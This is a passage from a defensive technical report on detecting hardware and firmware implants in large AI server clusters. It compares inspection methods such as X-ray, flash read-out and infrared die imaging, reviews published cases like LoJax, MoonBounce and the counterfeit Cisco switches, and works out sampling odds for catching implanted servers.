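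Motion and Mechatronics, a trade site promoting Omron's machines, argues that flat X-ray images are inadequate for AI server boards because heat sinks and shields hide so many connections. The claim is promotional, but the physical problem is real. Omron sells a separate model, the VT-X850, with a more powerful X-ray source for parts under thick heat sinks and room for assemblies of almost 40 kg. It is meant for checking large joints such as power connectors, so an owner should test whether it can also find a grain-sized chip under a cooler.

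The alternative is to remove the coolers, which can also be too tall for the machine. The standard VT-X750 has room for parts up to 40 mm high, or 90 mm with an option, and many air-cooled GPUs have taller heat sinks.

An owner who is mainly worried about the BMC may be able to leave the coolers on, because the connection between the BMC and its flash chip covers a small part of the motherboard, often away from the largest heat sinks. At Shichiro's 3.2 seconds per field of view, forty closely spaced fields would take about two minutes. This is a sensible compromise for a large number of servers, although it would miss an implant elsewhere on the board.

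### Can the scan damage memory?

A flash chip stores each bit as electric charge in an insulated cell. X-rays can release some of this charge and, at high enough doses, change the bit. Radiation can also damage the cells of DRAM, a server's working memory, so that they lose charge faster.

Equipment makers treat this as a real concern. Shichiro explains that low-energy X-rays affect memory and other semiconductors, so Omron fitted an aluminium filter that removes them. The filter and a shorter scan reduced the dose to 23% of the older model's. Omron also supplies a program that estimates the dose for each component. On the 3D InCites podcast, Andrew Mathers of the equipment maker Nordson promotes a new scanning method partly because it exposes sensitive components to less radiation.

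These claims compare one machine with another, so they do not give a safe limit for a particular flash or DRAM chip. Factories routinely X-ray finished boards and would probably have noticed if many boards failed, which is reassuring. But a factory may program the flash after the scan, which would replace any lost charge, while the flash in a server that has been running for three years is not reprogrammed after it is scanned.

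The inspector can copy the flash externally before and after the scan, without starting the server in between, and compare the two dumps to see whether the X-ray changed anything. The first copy also preserves the evidence if the X-ray does change a bit. The inspector can remove memory modules before the scan, but not GPU memory, which sits inside the GPU's package. The owner should therefore scan a few spare boards several times and run long memory tests on them before exposing thousands of servers.

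### Opening a sample

A laboratory can check for substituted chips by dissolving the package with acid and examining the die under a microscope. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) recalls doing this to a set of memory cards sold as the same 2 GB Kingston product. Their insides varied greatly, and he suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs.

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors even in the newest chips, but the laboratory first has to remove the metal layers above them. This destroys the chip, and the result applies only to that chip. Opening two or three chips would probably be enough to expose seeding. But if 20 of the cluster's 12,500 servers carry a substitute, opening the chip in ten randomly chosen servers has only about a 1.6% chance of finding one.

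The laboratory also needs a genuine chip for comparison, preferably from another supplier. A different die does not prove tampering, since manufacturers sometimes revise a chip without changing its name. Even if the chips look identical, a small possibility of tampering remains. Huang cites research by Becker's team on changes to a transistor's doping, the traces of other elements that determine how it conducts. Electron microscopes and X-rays usually cannot detect such changes, and neither can Huang's own method.

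### Infrared light through the back of a chip

Huang, a hardware engineer known as bunnie, wanted a way to inspect a chip without removing it from its board. His method, IRIS, shines an infrared lamp through the back of the chip and photographs the light that reflects off the metal nearest the transistors. This works because silicon blocks visible light but is transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which an ordinary digital camera can detect once its infrared filter is removed. The signal is roughly a hundred times weaker than in visible light, so an exposure takes several seconds.

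One of his images shows a touchscreen controller 3.9 mm wide, with each pixel covering about 1.7 µm. The memory blocks, data converters and areas of general logic are clearly visible. A single logic gate made with 28 nm technology would be about 0.8 µm tall, too small to see. An inspector could therefore spot a different design or a large added circuit, but not a change to a few gates.

Huang suggests combining IRIS with a self-test built into the chip. A malicious chip could contain extra circuitry to pass the test, but if the test is demanding enough, that circuitry would be large enough for the camera to see. The self-test has to be part of the chip's design, so it does not help an owner with existing servers.

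Huang had to focus the early images carefully by hand and choose the sharp ones from dozens of blurry attempts. According to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*, he has since built a robot that does the work in minutes. That is fast enough for a few hundred chips, though the owner of a cluster would still have to open each server.

The serious limitation of IRIS is that it works only on chips with the back of the silicon exposed, which the programme for his 2024 talk describes as "a select but common type of chip". GPUs and server processors often use a suitable package, but a cooler, and sometimes a metal lid, covers it. The flash chips that a technician can grip with a clip, and many BMCs, come in moulded plastic that blocks infrared light, so IRIS cannot inspect them. These are the two kinds of chip that matter most for the attacks described so far. IRIS may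 be more useful for checking a separate security chip. bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* criticises the makers of such chips for giving users no way to tell a real one from a fake.

Where the method works, a large owner has an advantage over an individual. Huang points out that with a closed design, nobody outside the company knows what the die should look like, but the owner of 12,500 servers can compare thousands of supposedly identical chips and investigate any that differ. This comparison would work well against interdiction but not against seeding.

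### Electrical fingerprints and the "Parasitic Circus" test

Every component changes a board's electrical behaviour slightly, so an inspector might detect a substitute without seeing inside it. One approach measures the power delivery network, the wiring and components that supply the chips with current. An instrument called a vector network analyser sends small signals of many frequencies into the network and records how much comes back. The resulting curve has dips at resonant frequencies, which depend on the board's capacitance C and inductance L:

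f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

An added part changes the capacitance or inductance, which moves the dips in the measured curve. The inspector normally compares this curve with one from a golden (known-good) board. *Parasitic Circus* (Safa, Schaumont and Tajik, 2024) tested whether a simulation based on the design files could replace that board.

The team designed a board with 242 components and three separate power networks. Starting from a bare board, they added capacitors in steps until there were nine, simulating and measuring the curve each time. The capacitors stood in for tampering because adding a spy chip would also change the network's capacitance. The team then calculated the distance between each pair of curves using dynamic time warping, which tolerates small shifts between similar shapes and gives a lower distance for a better match.

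| Simulated reference | Distance of the matching board | Distance of the closest altered board | How that board differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 capacitors | 23.8 | 41.8 | One capacitor added |
| 3 capacitors | 30 | 33 | One capacitor removed |
| 5 capacitors | 21.3 | 60.2 | Two capacitors added |
| 7 capacitors | 170 | 715 | Two capacitors removed |
| 9 capacitors | 212 | 1,210 | Two capacitors removed |

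The matching board was the closest in every row, which is promising. The margin was narrow for three capacitors because the capacitor in question belonged to a neighbouring power network and the instrument could detect it only indirectly.

But an inspector without a golden board would have to choose the maximum acceptable distance in advance, and no single value works for all five references. With a limit of 250, the inspector would accept every matching board but also three of the altered ones in the table. With a limit of 32, the inspector would reject those three but also the matching boards with seven and nine capacitors. The seven-capacitor board was closer to the simulation with five capacitors (60.2) than to its own (170).

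The evidence on substituted parts is weaker. Safa and colleagues had no counterfeit components, so they changed the values in the simulation, including a roughly tenfold change in inductance. The distances rose to between 856 and 1,205. This shows the method can detect a part with very different electrical properties, but a careful attacker would choose one that behaves much like the original. They also note that changes inside a chip tend to appear at higher frequencies than the ones they measured.

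A server motherboard has several times as many components and many more power networks, and the team leaves larger systems to future work. An owner could improve the odds by comparing real boards with each other, which avoids simulation errors and needs no design files. It is unknown how often the method would then catch a substituted BMC. Before anyone relied on it, it would be worth testing on a few dozen servers, some with deliberately altered boards.

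### What Supermicro's factory checks can catch

In his 2018 letter denying Bloomberg's allegations, Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company "periodically" spot-checked and X-rayed its motherboards. Hudson quotes the letter and considers what such checks would find.

X-ray spot checks are strongest against seeding. Suppose, for illustration, that the factory X-rays one board in a hundred. If someone has put a part between the layers of every board in a production run, the first scan could reveal it. If only 20 boards carry the part, the factory has about an 18% chance of scanning at least one of them.

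Other steps in the process also make it risky for an attacker to hide a part between the board's layers. Workers press the layers together in a room where nobody normally solders components, so soldering tools would look out of place. Test probes then check the board's electrical connections and would detect a part that changed them, unless the attacker had also altered the test equipment or its software. Hudson points out that if anyone found the part, it would have no innocent explanation.

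Electrical tests are less useful against an implant that stays dormant. Mehta and colleagues explain that probes detect only changes at the points they touch, and functional tests detect only changes in the functions they exercise. A substituted chip that performs the original's functions would pass both, and probably the X-ray inspection too.

The best protection against substitution during assembly may be to control where the chips come from. Some companies told Hudson that they buy their most valuable chips from trusted suppliers and send an employee to the factory with the reels to watch the machine place the chips. A large buyer could ask its server manufacturer to do this for BMCs and flash chips. This would not help if the supplier's own chips were malicious, but it would remove an easy opportunity for anyone else who handles the chips to substitute them.

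Factory checks cannot detect interdiction, so a buyer could ask the manufacturer to X-ray each board before shipping and keep the image under the board's serial number. The buyer could then X-ray a sample of boards on arrival and compare each with its earlier image. Any part added in transit would stand out, but a chip swapped for one with a similar die and wiring might not.

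## What inspections of real hardware have found

Few cases of tampered hardware have been publicly reported, and the best-known one has the weakest evidence. The table lists them roughly from best to worst documented.

| Case | What someone examined | Method | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit Cisco switches, 2020 | Two counterfeits and a genuine switch | Board comparison, desoldered flash, recorded signals | A detailed report with photographs |
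| LoJax, 2018 | The boot flash of at least one computer | A software scanner | A detailed report |
| MoonBounce, 2022 | The boot flash of one computer | A software scanner | A detailed report |
| NSA implants, 2013 | No captured device | None | Leaked internal documents |
| Trackers in AI server shipments, 2025 | Servers and their packaging | Opening them | News reporting, mostly from unnamed sources |
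| Radios in power equipment, 2025 | Inverters and batteries | Teardown | News reporting from unnamed sources |
| Supermicro motherboards, 2018 and 2021 | Boards, according to unnamed sources | Unclear | News reporting with illustrations |

### The NSA's catalogue and intercepted shipments

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) carried out interdiction. According to Hudson's summary in *Modchips of the State*, NSA staff intercepted shipments of equipment such as Cisco switches, opened the packaging, installed implants, carefully resealed the boxes and returned them to the carrier.

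A leaked NSA catalogue, which Der Spiegel published in December 2013, lists hardware and firmware implants. Hudson mentions GODSURGE, a hardware implant for Dell servers that connected to the processor's debugging interface, and FIREWALK, a small processor inside an Ethernet socket.

An inspector with a golden board might have spotted GODSURGE as an extra part. FIREWALK would have been harder to find because it looked like an ordinary socket from the outside. In October 2018, Bloomberg alleged that someone had found an implant in a server's Ethernet connector. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, Wood (2018) thought this was most likely another harmless part mistaken for an implant. He may well be right, but FIREWALK is a good reason to X-ray an odd socket and compare it with a genuine one before dismissing it.

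Hudson argues that interdiction suits a spy agency better than seeding because the implant goes only to the intended target, and if someone finds it, it is hard to tell who put it there. A seeded implant may also reach other customers, who might discover it.

In a post on Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick also concludes from the catalogue that a hardware implant works most efficiently if it gives software privileged access and leaves the rest to the software. Such an implant would do very little after the first few minutes, so someone watching network traffic might never connect it with the intrusion, but the part would still be on the board for an inspector to find.

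The leaked documents are strong evidence that the NSA had these tools and used interdiction. They contain no information about how often a buyer's inspection would have found an implant.

### LoJax and MoonBounce

There is much better evidence of firmware implants in use, because researchers have recovered altered firmware, such as iLOBleed, from victims' machines. Software scanners found two others, LoJax and MoonBounce, in the flash that holds the host's boot firmware.

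*LoJax* (2018), by the security company ESET, describes the work of Sednit, a hacking group also called APT28 or Fancy Bear. ESET first found altered copies of an anti-theft program called LoJack at organisations, mostly government bodies, in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe. With some copies, it also found tools that could read a computer's SPI flash, add a malicious module to the image and write the result back.

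The tools showed what the attackers wanted to do, but not that they had succeeded. ESET therefore searched the data its firmware scanner had collected from customers' computers and found the module in the flash of at least one machine. The module reinstalled the attackers' program each time Windows started, even if the owner had replaced the hard drive.

Comparing a dump with the vendor's file would have easily exposed LoJax, because the attackers' tool added a new module and deleted any existing module for reading Windows disks. The version ESET analysed could infect only fairly old or badly configured computers.

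MoonBounce, which Kaspersky disclosed in 2022, modified an existing firmware module, so listing the modules would have shown nothing extra or missing. Comparing each module's hash with the hash of the same module in the vendor's release would have revealed the change. Searching the hard drive would not have helped, because this infection chain ran entirely in memory and left no files there.

Kaspersky found MoonBounce on a single computer through logs from the firmware scanner it had included in its products since early 2019. The company attributed the attack to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, with medium to high confidence. It assumed that the attackers had infected the firmware remotely, but did not have enough evidence to trace how. It counted MoonBounce as the third publicly known implant in a computer's SPI flash, after LoJax and MosaicRegressor, the second of which it had reported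 in October 2020.

Three cases in about three years suggest that such implants are rare, but the count is hard to interpret because researchers relied on scanners' logs to find them. LoJax and MoonBounce evidently did not falsify what the scanners read. An implant that did, as in Haruyama's demonstration, would not appear in the logs or the count.

An external read-out would have detected both implants, since the altered bytes were in the flash. But ESET and Kaspersky could search many customers' computers without opening them, whereas reading the flash with a clip and a programmer requires opening each machine. External read-out may be most useful for checking a sample of machines that a software scanner has already passed, because it could expose implants that scanners miss, which are the least likely to appear in the public record.

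### Added circuitry in counterfeit Cisco switches

In autumn 2019, some of an IT company's Cisco network switches stopped working after a software upgrade and turned out to be counterfeits. The company asked the security firm F-Secure whether they also contained a backdoor. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes the investigation, which is the most thorough published example of the methods covered so far, although it concerned a switch, not a server.

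F-Secure had two counterfeit switches, one working (A) and one that the upgrade had broken (B). It also had a switch from an authorised distributor, and the manufacturer had confirmed that this switch was genuine.

The team first compared the boards and found that both counterfeits lacked a holographic sticker that the genuine switch had. Counterfeit A had traces of soldering flux around its flash chip, which suggested that someone had replaced the chip. The underside of A's processor board had an extra part, a tiny circuit board covered in resin and wired to a small memory chip.

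Counterfeit B had a different chip in the memory chip's position instead of an added board. The chip was in an unusual package, and someone had removed its markings with a laser. Counting the parts would have exposed the extra board on A but not the substitute chip on B.

Wood had predicted roughly this difference two years earlier. Someone who modifies a finished board has to attach the implant with wires that a trained inspector can see, whereas a change to the board's design is largely undetectable without the original design files. F-Secure detected the change without those files because it had a genuine board to compare it with, and because the counterfeiters had erased the chip's markings, which made it stand out.

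The switches' own software was much less informative. F-Secure copied the operating system file from A through the switch's console and found that its hash matched that of Cisco's official file. B reported at start-up that its software had passed signature verification, shortly before another check failed.

The team then desoldered the 128 MB flash chip from each of the three switches, read it with a programmer and soldered it back. The genuine switch was a poor reference for the dumps because it ran different software versions. F-Secure had to search several official Cisco releases to find one containing the same bootloaders as A.

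Comparing A's bootloaders with those in the release revealed that someone had changed eight bytes in one of them and added a larger block of code at its end. Both counterfeits also had random-looking data near the end of the flash, where the genuine chip was erased. On A, this data was disguised code that disabled the operating system's authenticity checks after the operating system had loaded into memory. The operating system file on the flash remained genuine, so its hash matched.

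F-Secure then recorded the signals between A's small memory chip and the main processor to find out how the altered bootloader had passed its signature check. A security unit inside the processor read one program file twice, first to verify it and then to run it. The added circuit let the genuine data through the first time and changed some of it the second time. Apart from those changes, the data matched the genuine switch's. An inspector who had only removed the memory chip and read it would probably have found nothing wrong.

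Counterfeit A is therefore a real example of the in-line alteration that makes the first premise false. The counterfeiters' circuit was reliable enough to sell, unlike Hudson's laboratory prototype. Its task was easier, though, because it had its own power supply and a connection to the clock signal, and Hudson's prototype had neither. Even so, in-line alteration is probably practical for others, not only for intelligence agencies.

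Janushkevich calls the circuit an implant, but it gave nobody access to the switch. All the changes that F-Secure could read served to get past authenticity checks, and the company concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that there was no backdoor. That conclusion is stronger for A than for B, because the data from B's substitute chip appeared to be encrypted and the team could not analyse it further.

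The owner noticed these counterfeit switches because the upgrade overwrote their altered bootloader, so the investigation started from a known fault rather than from an inspection. If the counterfeiters' changes had survived upgrades, the switches might have stayed in use for years. FitzPatrick had already written on Securing Hardware that almost every published picture of a hardware implant actually shows a device for bypassing anti-counterfeiting checks.

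### Radios in power equipment and trackers in AI servers

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found communication devices not listed in the product documents. The devices were in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid. The experts had also found undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined.

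The report is modest evidence that routine teardowns can find parts that the documentation omits. It is much weaker evidence of sabotage, because a manufacturer might fit a radio for remote maintenance, or use the same circuit board in several products, and fail to update the manual. To determine whether it was sabotage, someone would have to analyse the radio's firmware and find out whom it could contact. A cellular radio is also far easier to spot than a chip the size of a grain of rice, since it normally comes as a sizeable module with an antenna.

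In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips and servers, to catch buyers who diverted them to China in breach of export controls. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers.

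A tracker reports a server's location but gives nobody control over the server, so it is not an implant. Still, this case is the closest in the record to one involving an AI cluster. If the report is right, a government recently hid devices inside some AI servers while they were in transit. Buyers found some of those devices.

The resellers had an unusually strong reason to look and knew what to look for, and some of the trackers were about the size of a smartphone. The resellers' success shows that opening a server on arrival is worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that they would notice a substituted flash chip.

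### Bloomberg's Supermicro allegations

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. Meyer (2018) summarises the claims in *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*. Security testers had supposedly found the chips while examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Apple had supposedly found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in 2015.

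Bloomberg said 17 people had confirmed parts of the story, including six current and former national security officials, three Apple insiders and two people at Amazon's cloud business. According to Hudson, one official said almost 30 companies were affected. He also notes that the claim about chips between a board's layers came from one person, who had seen pictures of them.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied the story in detail. Amazon's security chief wrote that the company had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards, and Apple's chief executive said "This did not happen." The US Director of National Intelligence had seen no evidence of the attack. Wood adds that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the British and Canadian cybersecurity authorities all said they were unaware of it.

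These denials are probably too specific to be just careful wording. A company might want to hide such a discovery, or a government might order it to, but hiding this one would have required several companies and agencies to issue false statements. It seems more likely that some of Bloomberg's sources misunderstood a real incident.

In December 2018 Supermicro told its customers that an outside investigations firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article and boards bought by companies the article had named. Reuters identified the firm as Nardello & Co. and reported that it had also examined design files and software. This is useful evidence against seeding, though it reveals little about interdiction. But Supermicro commissioned the review and released a letter about it rather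 than a full laboratory report.

Bloomberg never retracted the story, and on 12 February 2021 it published a longer one. Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) lists three alleged incidents:

- In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handle start-up.
- In 2014 Intel found that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
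- In 2015 the FBI issued a warning to several companies.

As described, the 2010 and 2014 incidents involved altered code and a malicious download, and neither needed an extra chip. Even if both happened, they would not confirm the story about added chips. If the 2010 account is true, comparing a dump with a known-good image would probably have found the hidden code.

Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It also quoted the NSA as saying it "cannot confirm that this incident" or the response to it ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, points out that Bloomberg did not develop its claims about Apple and Amazon any further. He credits the article with new details about alleged American investigations of Supermicro, but their outcome was unclear. He quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher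 at the University of Texas, who objected to its "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and urged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had.

Many specialists thought the attack was technically possible. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Cambridge hardware security researcher Theodore Markettos agreed with Hudson that Bloomberg's pictures put the chip in the right place to compromise the BMC. But he stressed that the story offered "few facts, and much supposition".

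The pictures are a poor guide for an inspector. FitzPatrick thought they showed one of the smallest components sold as a "coupler", the word Bloomberg's sources had used. Motherboards do not normally contain that part, so it would have stood out. Another outlet's source had described a white chip with eight pins. Anyone who searched their servers for the pictured part might therefore have been looking for something that never existed.

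### Why has nobody published a specimen?

After Bloomberg's 2018 story, FitzPatrick wrote that "we've never actually seen deployed hardware backdoors in servers". No confirmed example appears to have become public since. His view deserves some weight because he has reviewed server hardware for backdoors several times and, as a teacher of hardware security, has little reason to play down the danger. But he was confident that the story contained some truth, and suspected that details had been lost as it passed from person to person.

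In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) considered the attack plausible, but thought that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph would have appeared by then. Hackett also asked why there was no photograph more than two years later. FitzPatrick added that if millions of altered boards all contacted the same server, everyone would notice.

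A cluster administrator who commented on Markettos's article expected servers to leave a company like Amazon after three to five years. Some boards from 2015 should therefore have reached the second-hand market by about 2020, unless their owners destroyed them.

Implants may go unreported because hardly anyone looks closely enough to find them. Few owners take a working server apart, and a company that finds something may prefer to tell only its lawyers and the government. Wood advised against detailed forensic inspection of a server that shows no symptoms, partly because the result would probably be inconclusive. If most owners follow that advice, the lack of reports from them is weak evidence that their servers are clean.

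A lack of published findings is stronger evidence against an implant when the implant would have been on more boards and each inspection was more likely to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that someone has put an implant in every board of one model. Five independent teams each examine one board and would publish anything they found. Each team has a 50% chance of detecting the implant if it is there, so the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If none of them publishes a finding, the probability that the boards carry the implant falls from 50% to about 3%.

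If each team had a sensitivity of only 10%, all five would miss an implant 59% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability that one is present only to 37%. Adding teams that use the same method may not help much, since an implant that looks right in one team's photographs will probably look right in everyone's.

The lack of reported implants is almost no evidence against interdiction. If an attacker altered 20 boards out of 12,500, and five teams each inspected one random board with a method that detects an implant half the time, the chance that any team would find one is about 0.4%. If the probability of such an attack was 50% before the inspections, it would still be 49.9% after all five teams reported nothing.

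The lack of a specimen is therefore good evidence against the broadest version of Bloomberg's story, in which altered boards went to dozens of companies, but weak evidence against a few implants in carefully chosen shipments, which is how the leaked documents describe the NSA's work.

Another commenter on Markettos's article objected to this reasoning, because once people treat missing evidence as proof of a successful conspiracy, no finding could refute the claim. The commenter suggested that a fair test would be to produce a couple of boards with the implant and a brief account of where they came from and how they worked. F-Secure did something close to this for the Cisco switches, with photographs, recorded signals and a comparison with a genuine unit.

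Until someone publishes details of a server implant, inspectors have no public indicators of compromise, the specific signs that would let them recognise a known implant on another board. They have to look for anything unusual instead, which is slower and produces more false alarms. An owner who finds an implant could help other owners by publishing clear photographs of it, its position on the board, and any code recovered from it.

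## How much of a large AI cluster inspection can cover

An inspection can miss an implant because nobody checked the part of the server that contains it, because nobody opened that server, or because the attacker installed it after the inspection. Inspecting more servers helps only with the second problem. The owner needs other methods to cover unchecked parts and needs to inspect servers again to find implants installed later.

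### Seventy entries in one server's firmware list

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a current eight-GPU server, like those in the example cluster. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* shows the 70-entry list of installed firmware that the server's update program prints. Eight entries are InfoROMs, small stores of settings and records that belong to the GPUs and have no separate update file. The other 62 are devices with their own firmware.

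The page gives version numbers but not the type of memory for each entry, so the right-hand column below is an estimate based on how manufacturers usually build such parts.

| Entries in the list | Number | Can an external programmer read the firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Host BMC, a second BMC on the GPU tray, host boot firmware | 3 | Yes, if the security chip guarding the flash allows it |
| NVSwitches (chips that link the GPUs), their management network controller and a programmable logic chip | 4 | Probably, on the same condition |
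| GPUs | 8 | Probably, once the cooler is off |
| Network adapters | 10 | Probably |
| PCIe switches, which connect other devices to the main processors | 2 | Probably |
| InfoROMs | 8 | Probably, together with the GPU's firmware |
| Security chips that guard other devices' flash | 7 | Probably not |
| Small controllers labelled "SMA" | 12 | Probably not |
| CPLDs (simple programmable logic chips) | 4 | Rarely, because of read protection |
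| Power supplies | 12 | Not with a flash programmer |

On this estimate, a team that reads every flash chip it can reach covers 35 of the 70 entries. A more realistic visit covers only the 3 entries in the first row, or about 4%. That figure understates the value of the visit, because an intruder in the host BMC can do far more than one in a power supply. But the inspectors should record that they read three devices, not that the server's firmware is clean.

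Seventy is also a minimum. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* names firmware for two kinds of solid-state drive, an Intel network adapter and a TPM (a security chip used in attestation), none of which appears in the list. The guide also helps identify two adapters that the list calls "CX7NIC". Their version numbers start with 32, like those of the BlueField-3, so they are probably BlueField DPUs, which are small computers that run their own operating systems.

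The server compiles the list itself, so it is useful for planning an inspection but weak as evidence. Even in NVIDIA's example, the program marks one PCIe switch as up to date although its version is 1.0.8 and the package's is 0.0.8. The update guide shows that 1.0.8 is correct. NVIDIA's equivalent page for the older DGX B200 has 66 entries, but some appear to be copied from a still older machine. An owner should ask the manufacturer for a complete list, with the memory type and position of each device, before the first server arrives.

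A rack-scale system has more places to check per GPU. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine trays for the switches that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists ten kinds of firmware for a compute tray and nine for a switch tray. It also lists firmware for the power shelves, whose power supplies can come from either of two makers. According to Lenovo's *compute tray firmware*, the administrator updates each of a tray's four network ports individually.

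If each compute tray has one host BMC and one BMC for its GPUs, and each switch tray has one BMC, the rack contains 45 BMCs. Nine DGX B300 servers, which also hold 72 GPUs, contain 18. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore have about 62,500 BMCs if built from these racks, or about 25,000 if built from DGX B300 servers. Some of the extra firmware is small but important. NVIDIA's manual for the earlier GB200's switch trays lists a 225 KB update file for a security chip and a 65 MB one for the BMC.

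### What each method finds

The next table shows how well each of the four main methods detects each kind of implant. Its entries apply when the team has a clean reference and can reach the relevant part. "Detects" means that a careful team should find the implant in a server it examines, though it may still make a mistake.

| Implant | Flash read-out | Photographs and component-count audit | X-ray | Opening the chips |
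|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered code in a flash chip that the team reads | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Altered code in memory that nobody reads | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Backdoor in the vendor's official firmware | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Extra part on the surface | Misses | Detects | Detects | May detect |
| Chip disguised as a resistor or capacitor | Misses | Misses | Detects | May detect |
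| Part between the board's layers | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Substituted chip with the right markings | Misses | May detect | May detect | Detects |
| Extra chip inside a genuine-looking package | Misses | Misses | May detect | Detects |
| Changed circuit on the chip itself | Misses | Misses | Misses | May detect |

Flash read-out is marked "Detects" in only one row, but that row contains every publicly documented server implant described so far, including iLOBleed. Photographs and X-rays cover most changes to the board. None of the four methods covers altered code in unread memory or a backdoor in the vendor's release.

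An attacker doesn't have to be among the richest to make the hardware changes in the bottom rows. In a chart that d'Antoine reproduces, Huang sorts hardware changes by how hard they are to make and detect, from parts added to a board to edits in a chip's design. D'Antoine also quotes Huang's estimate that wiring an extra chip inside a package would cost an attacker in the low tens of thousands of dollars, which an intelligence agency or a criminal group with a valuable target could easily afford.

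### The chance of catching one implanted server

Suppose a cluster has N servers and k of them carry an implant. Inspectors choose n servers at random, and their method has sensitivity s. They pick any given implanted server with probability n/N and then flag it with probability s, so they catch it with probability s·n/N. They miss it with probability 1 − s·n/N. To find nothing, they have to miss all k, so the probability that they catch at least one is

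P ≈ 1 − (1 − s·n/N)^k

This is approximate because the inspectors never choose the same server twice, so each choice slightly changes the odds for the rest. If there are more implanted servers than inspections, it is a little more accurate to count from the other side. Each inspection catches an implant with probability s·k/N, which gives

P ≈ 1 − (1 − s·k/N)^n

The example cluster has N = 12,500 servers. We first assume that the method is perfect, so s = 1. If an attacker has seeded 5% of the servers (625), then 59 inspections give a 95% chance of catching at least one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

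Inspection is far less effective when an attacker implants only a few chosen servers. If 10 servers carry an implant, inspecting 125 servers, or 1% of the cluster, gives only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. A 95% chance requires inspecting about 3,240 servers, more than a quarter of the cluster.

If inspecting a server with an implant reveals it only half the time (s = 0.5), the team needs about 6,470 inspections instead of 3,240. At that sensitivity, if only one server carries an implant, the team has at most a 50% chance of catching it even after opening all 12,500. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance.

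| Implanted servers | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 59 | 119 | about 600 |
| 20 | about 1,740 | about 3,480 | Out of reach (88% at most) |
| 10 | about 3,240 | about 6,470 | Out of reach (65% at most) |
| 1 | 11,875 | Out of reach (50% at most) | Out of reach (10% at most) |

*TPAD* (2015), a paper on detecting malicious circuits, considers the same problem for a buyer who destroys chips from a batch to look for altered ones. With 50 altered chips among 100,000, the buyer has to destroy 8% of the batch for a 99% chance of finding one. With 5 among 10,000, the figure is 58%. (The first formula above gives slightly more, about 9% and 60%.) Although 0.05% of the chips are altered in both batches, the chance of finding one depends on the number of altered chips and the share of the batch that the buyer tests. If a cluster contains three implants, an inspector therefore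 has to check about the same share of it for the same chance of finding one, whether the cluster is small or huge.

A clean sample can still leave hundreds of implanted servers undetected in the cluster. If inspectors open 125 random servers with a perfect method and find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 servers in the cluster carry an implant. If the method detects an implant only half the time (s = 0.5), that limit rises to about 590.

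A team that opens 3,240 servers will, on average, find two or three of the ten implants, so catching one implanted server does not mean removing them all. But the first find is much more useful than the others, because inspectors then know which part or which bytes to look for.

All these results depend on s, and nobody has published a good measurement of s for server implants. The problem extends beyond servers. A NIST report on hardware security in 5G supply chains concludes that physical measurements could inform risk assessments but are hard to evaluate quantitatively. It recommends developing standard test articles, which are specimens for comparing different methods.

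An owner can make its own test set by having someone outside the inspection team alter some spare boards and mix them in with the boards the team is about to inspect. If the team finds the change on all 20 altered boards, the owner can be 95% confident that s is at least 0.86 for changes of that kind. The test would not measure how well the team detects other kinds of change, so a team that catches 20 extra capacitors could still miss a substituted BMC.

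### Lots, shipments and repairs

Attackers work through particular factories, lorries and repair shops, so implants are likely to cluster in servers that passed through the same ones. An owner with good records of where each server has been can use this to choose which servers to inspect, whereas simple random sampling treats every server as equally suspect.

Suppose the 12,500 motherboards came in 25 production lots of 500, and an attacker altered one whole lot. With a perfect method, inspecting one server from each lot, 25 in total, is certain to catch it. Inspecting 25 servers chosen at random from the whole cluster would catch it only 64% of the time, because the sample might skip that lot. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of detecting an altered board (s = 0.5), inspecting five servers from every lot, 125 in total, gives a 97% chance of catching the attack, provided that the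 misses are independent.

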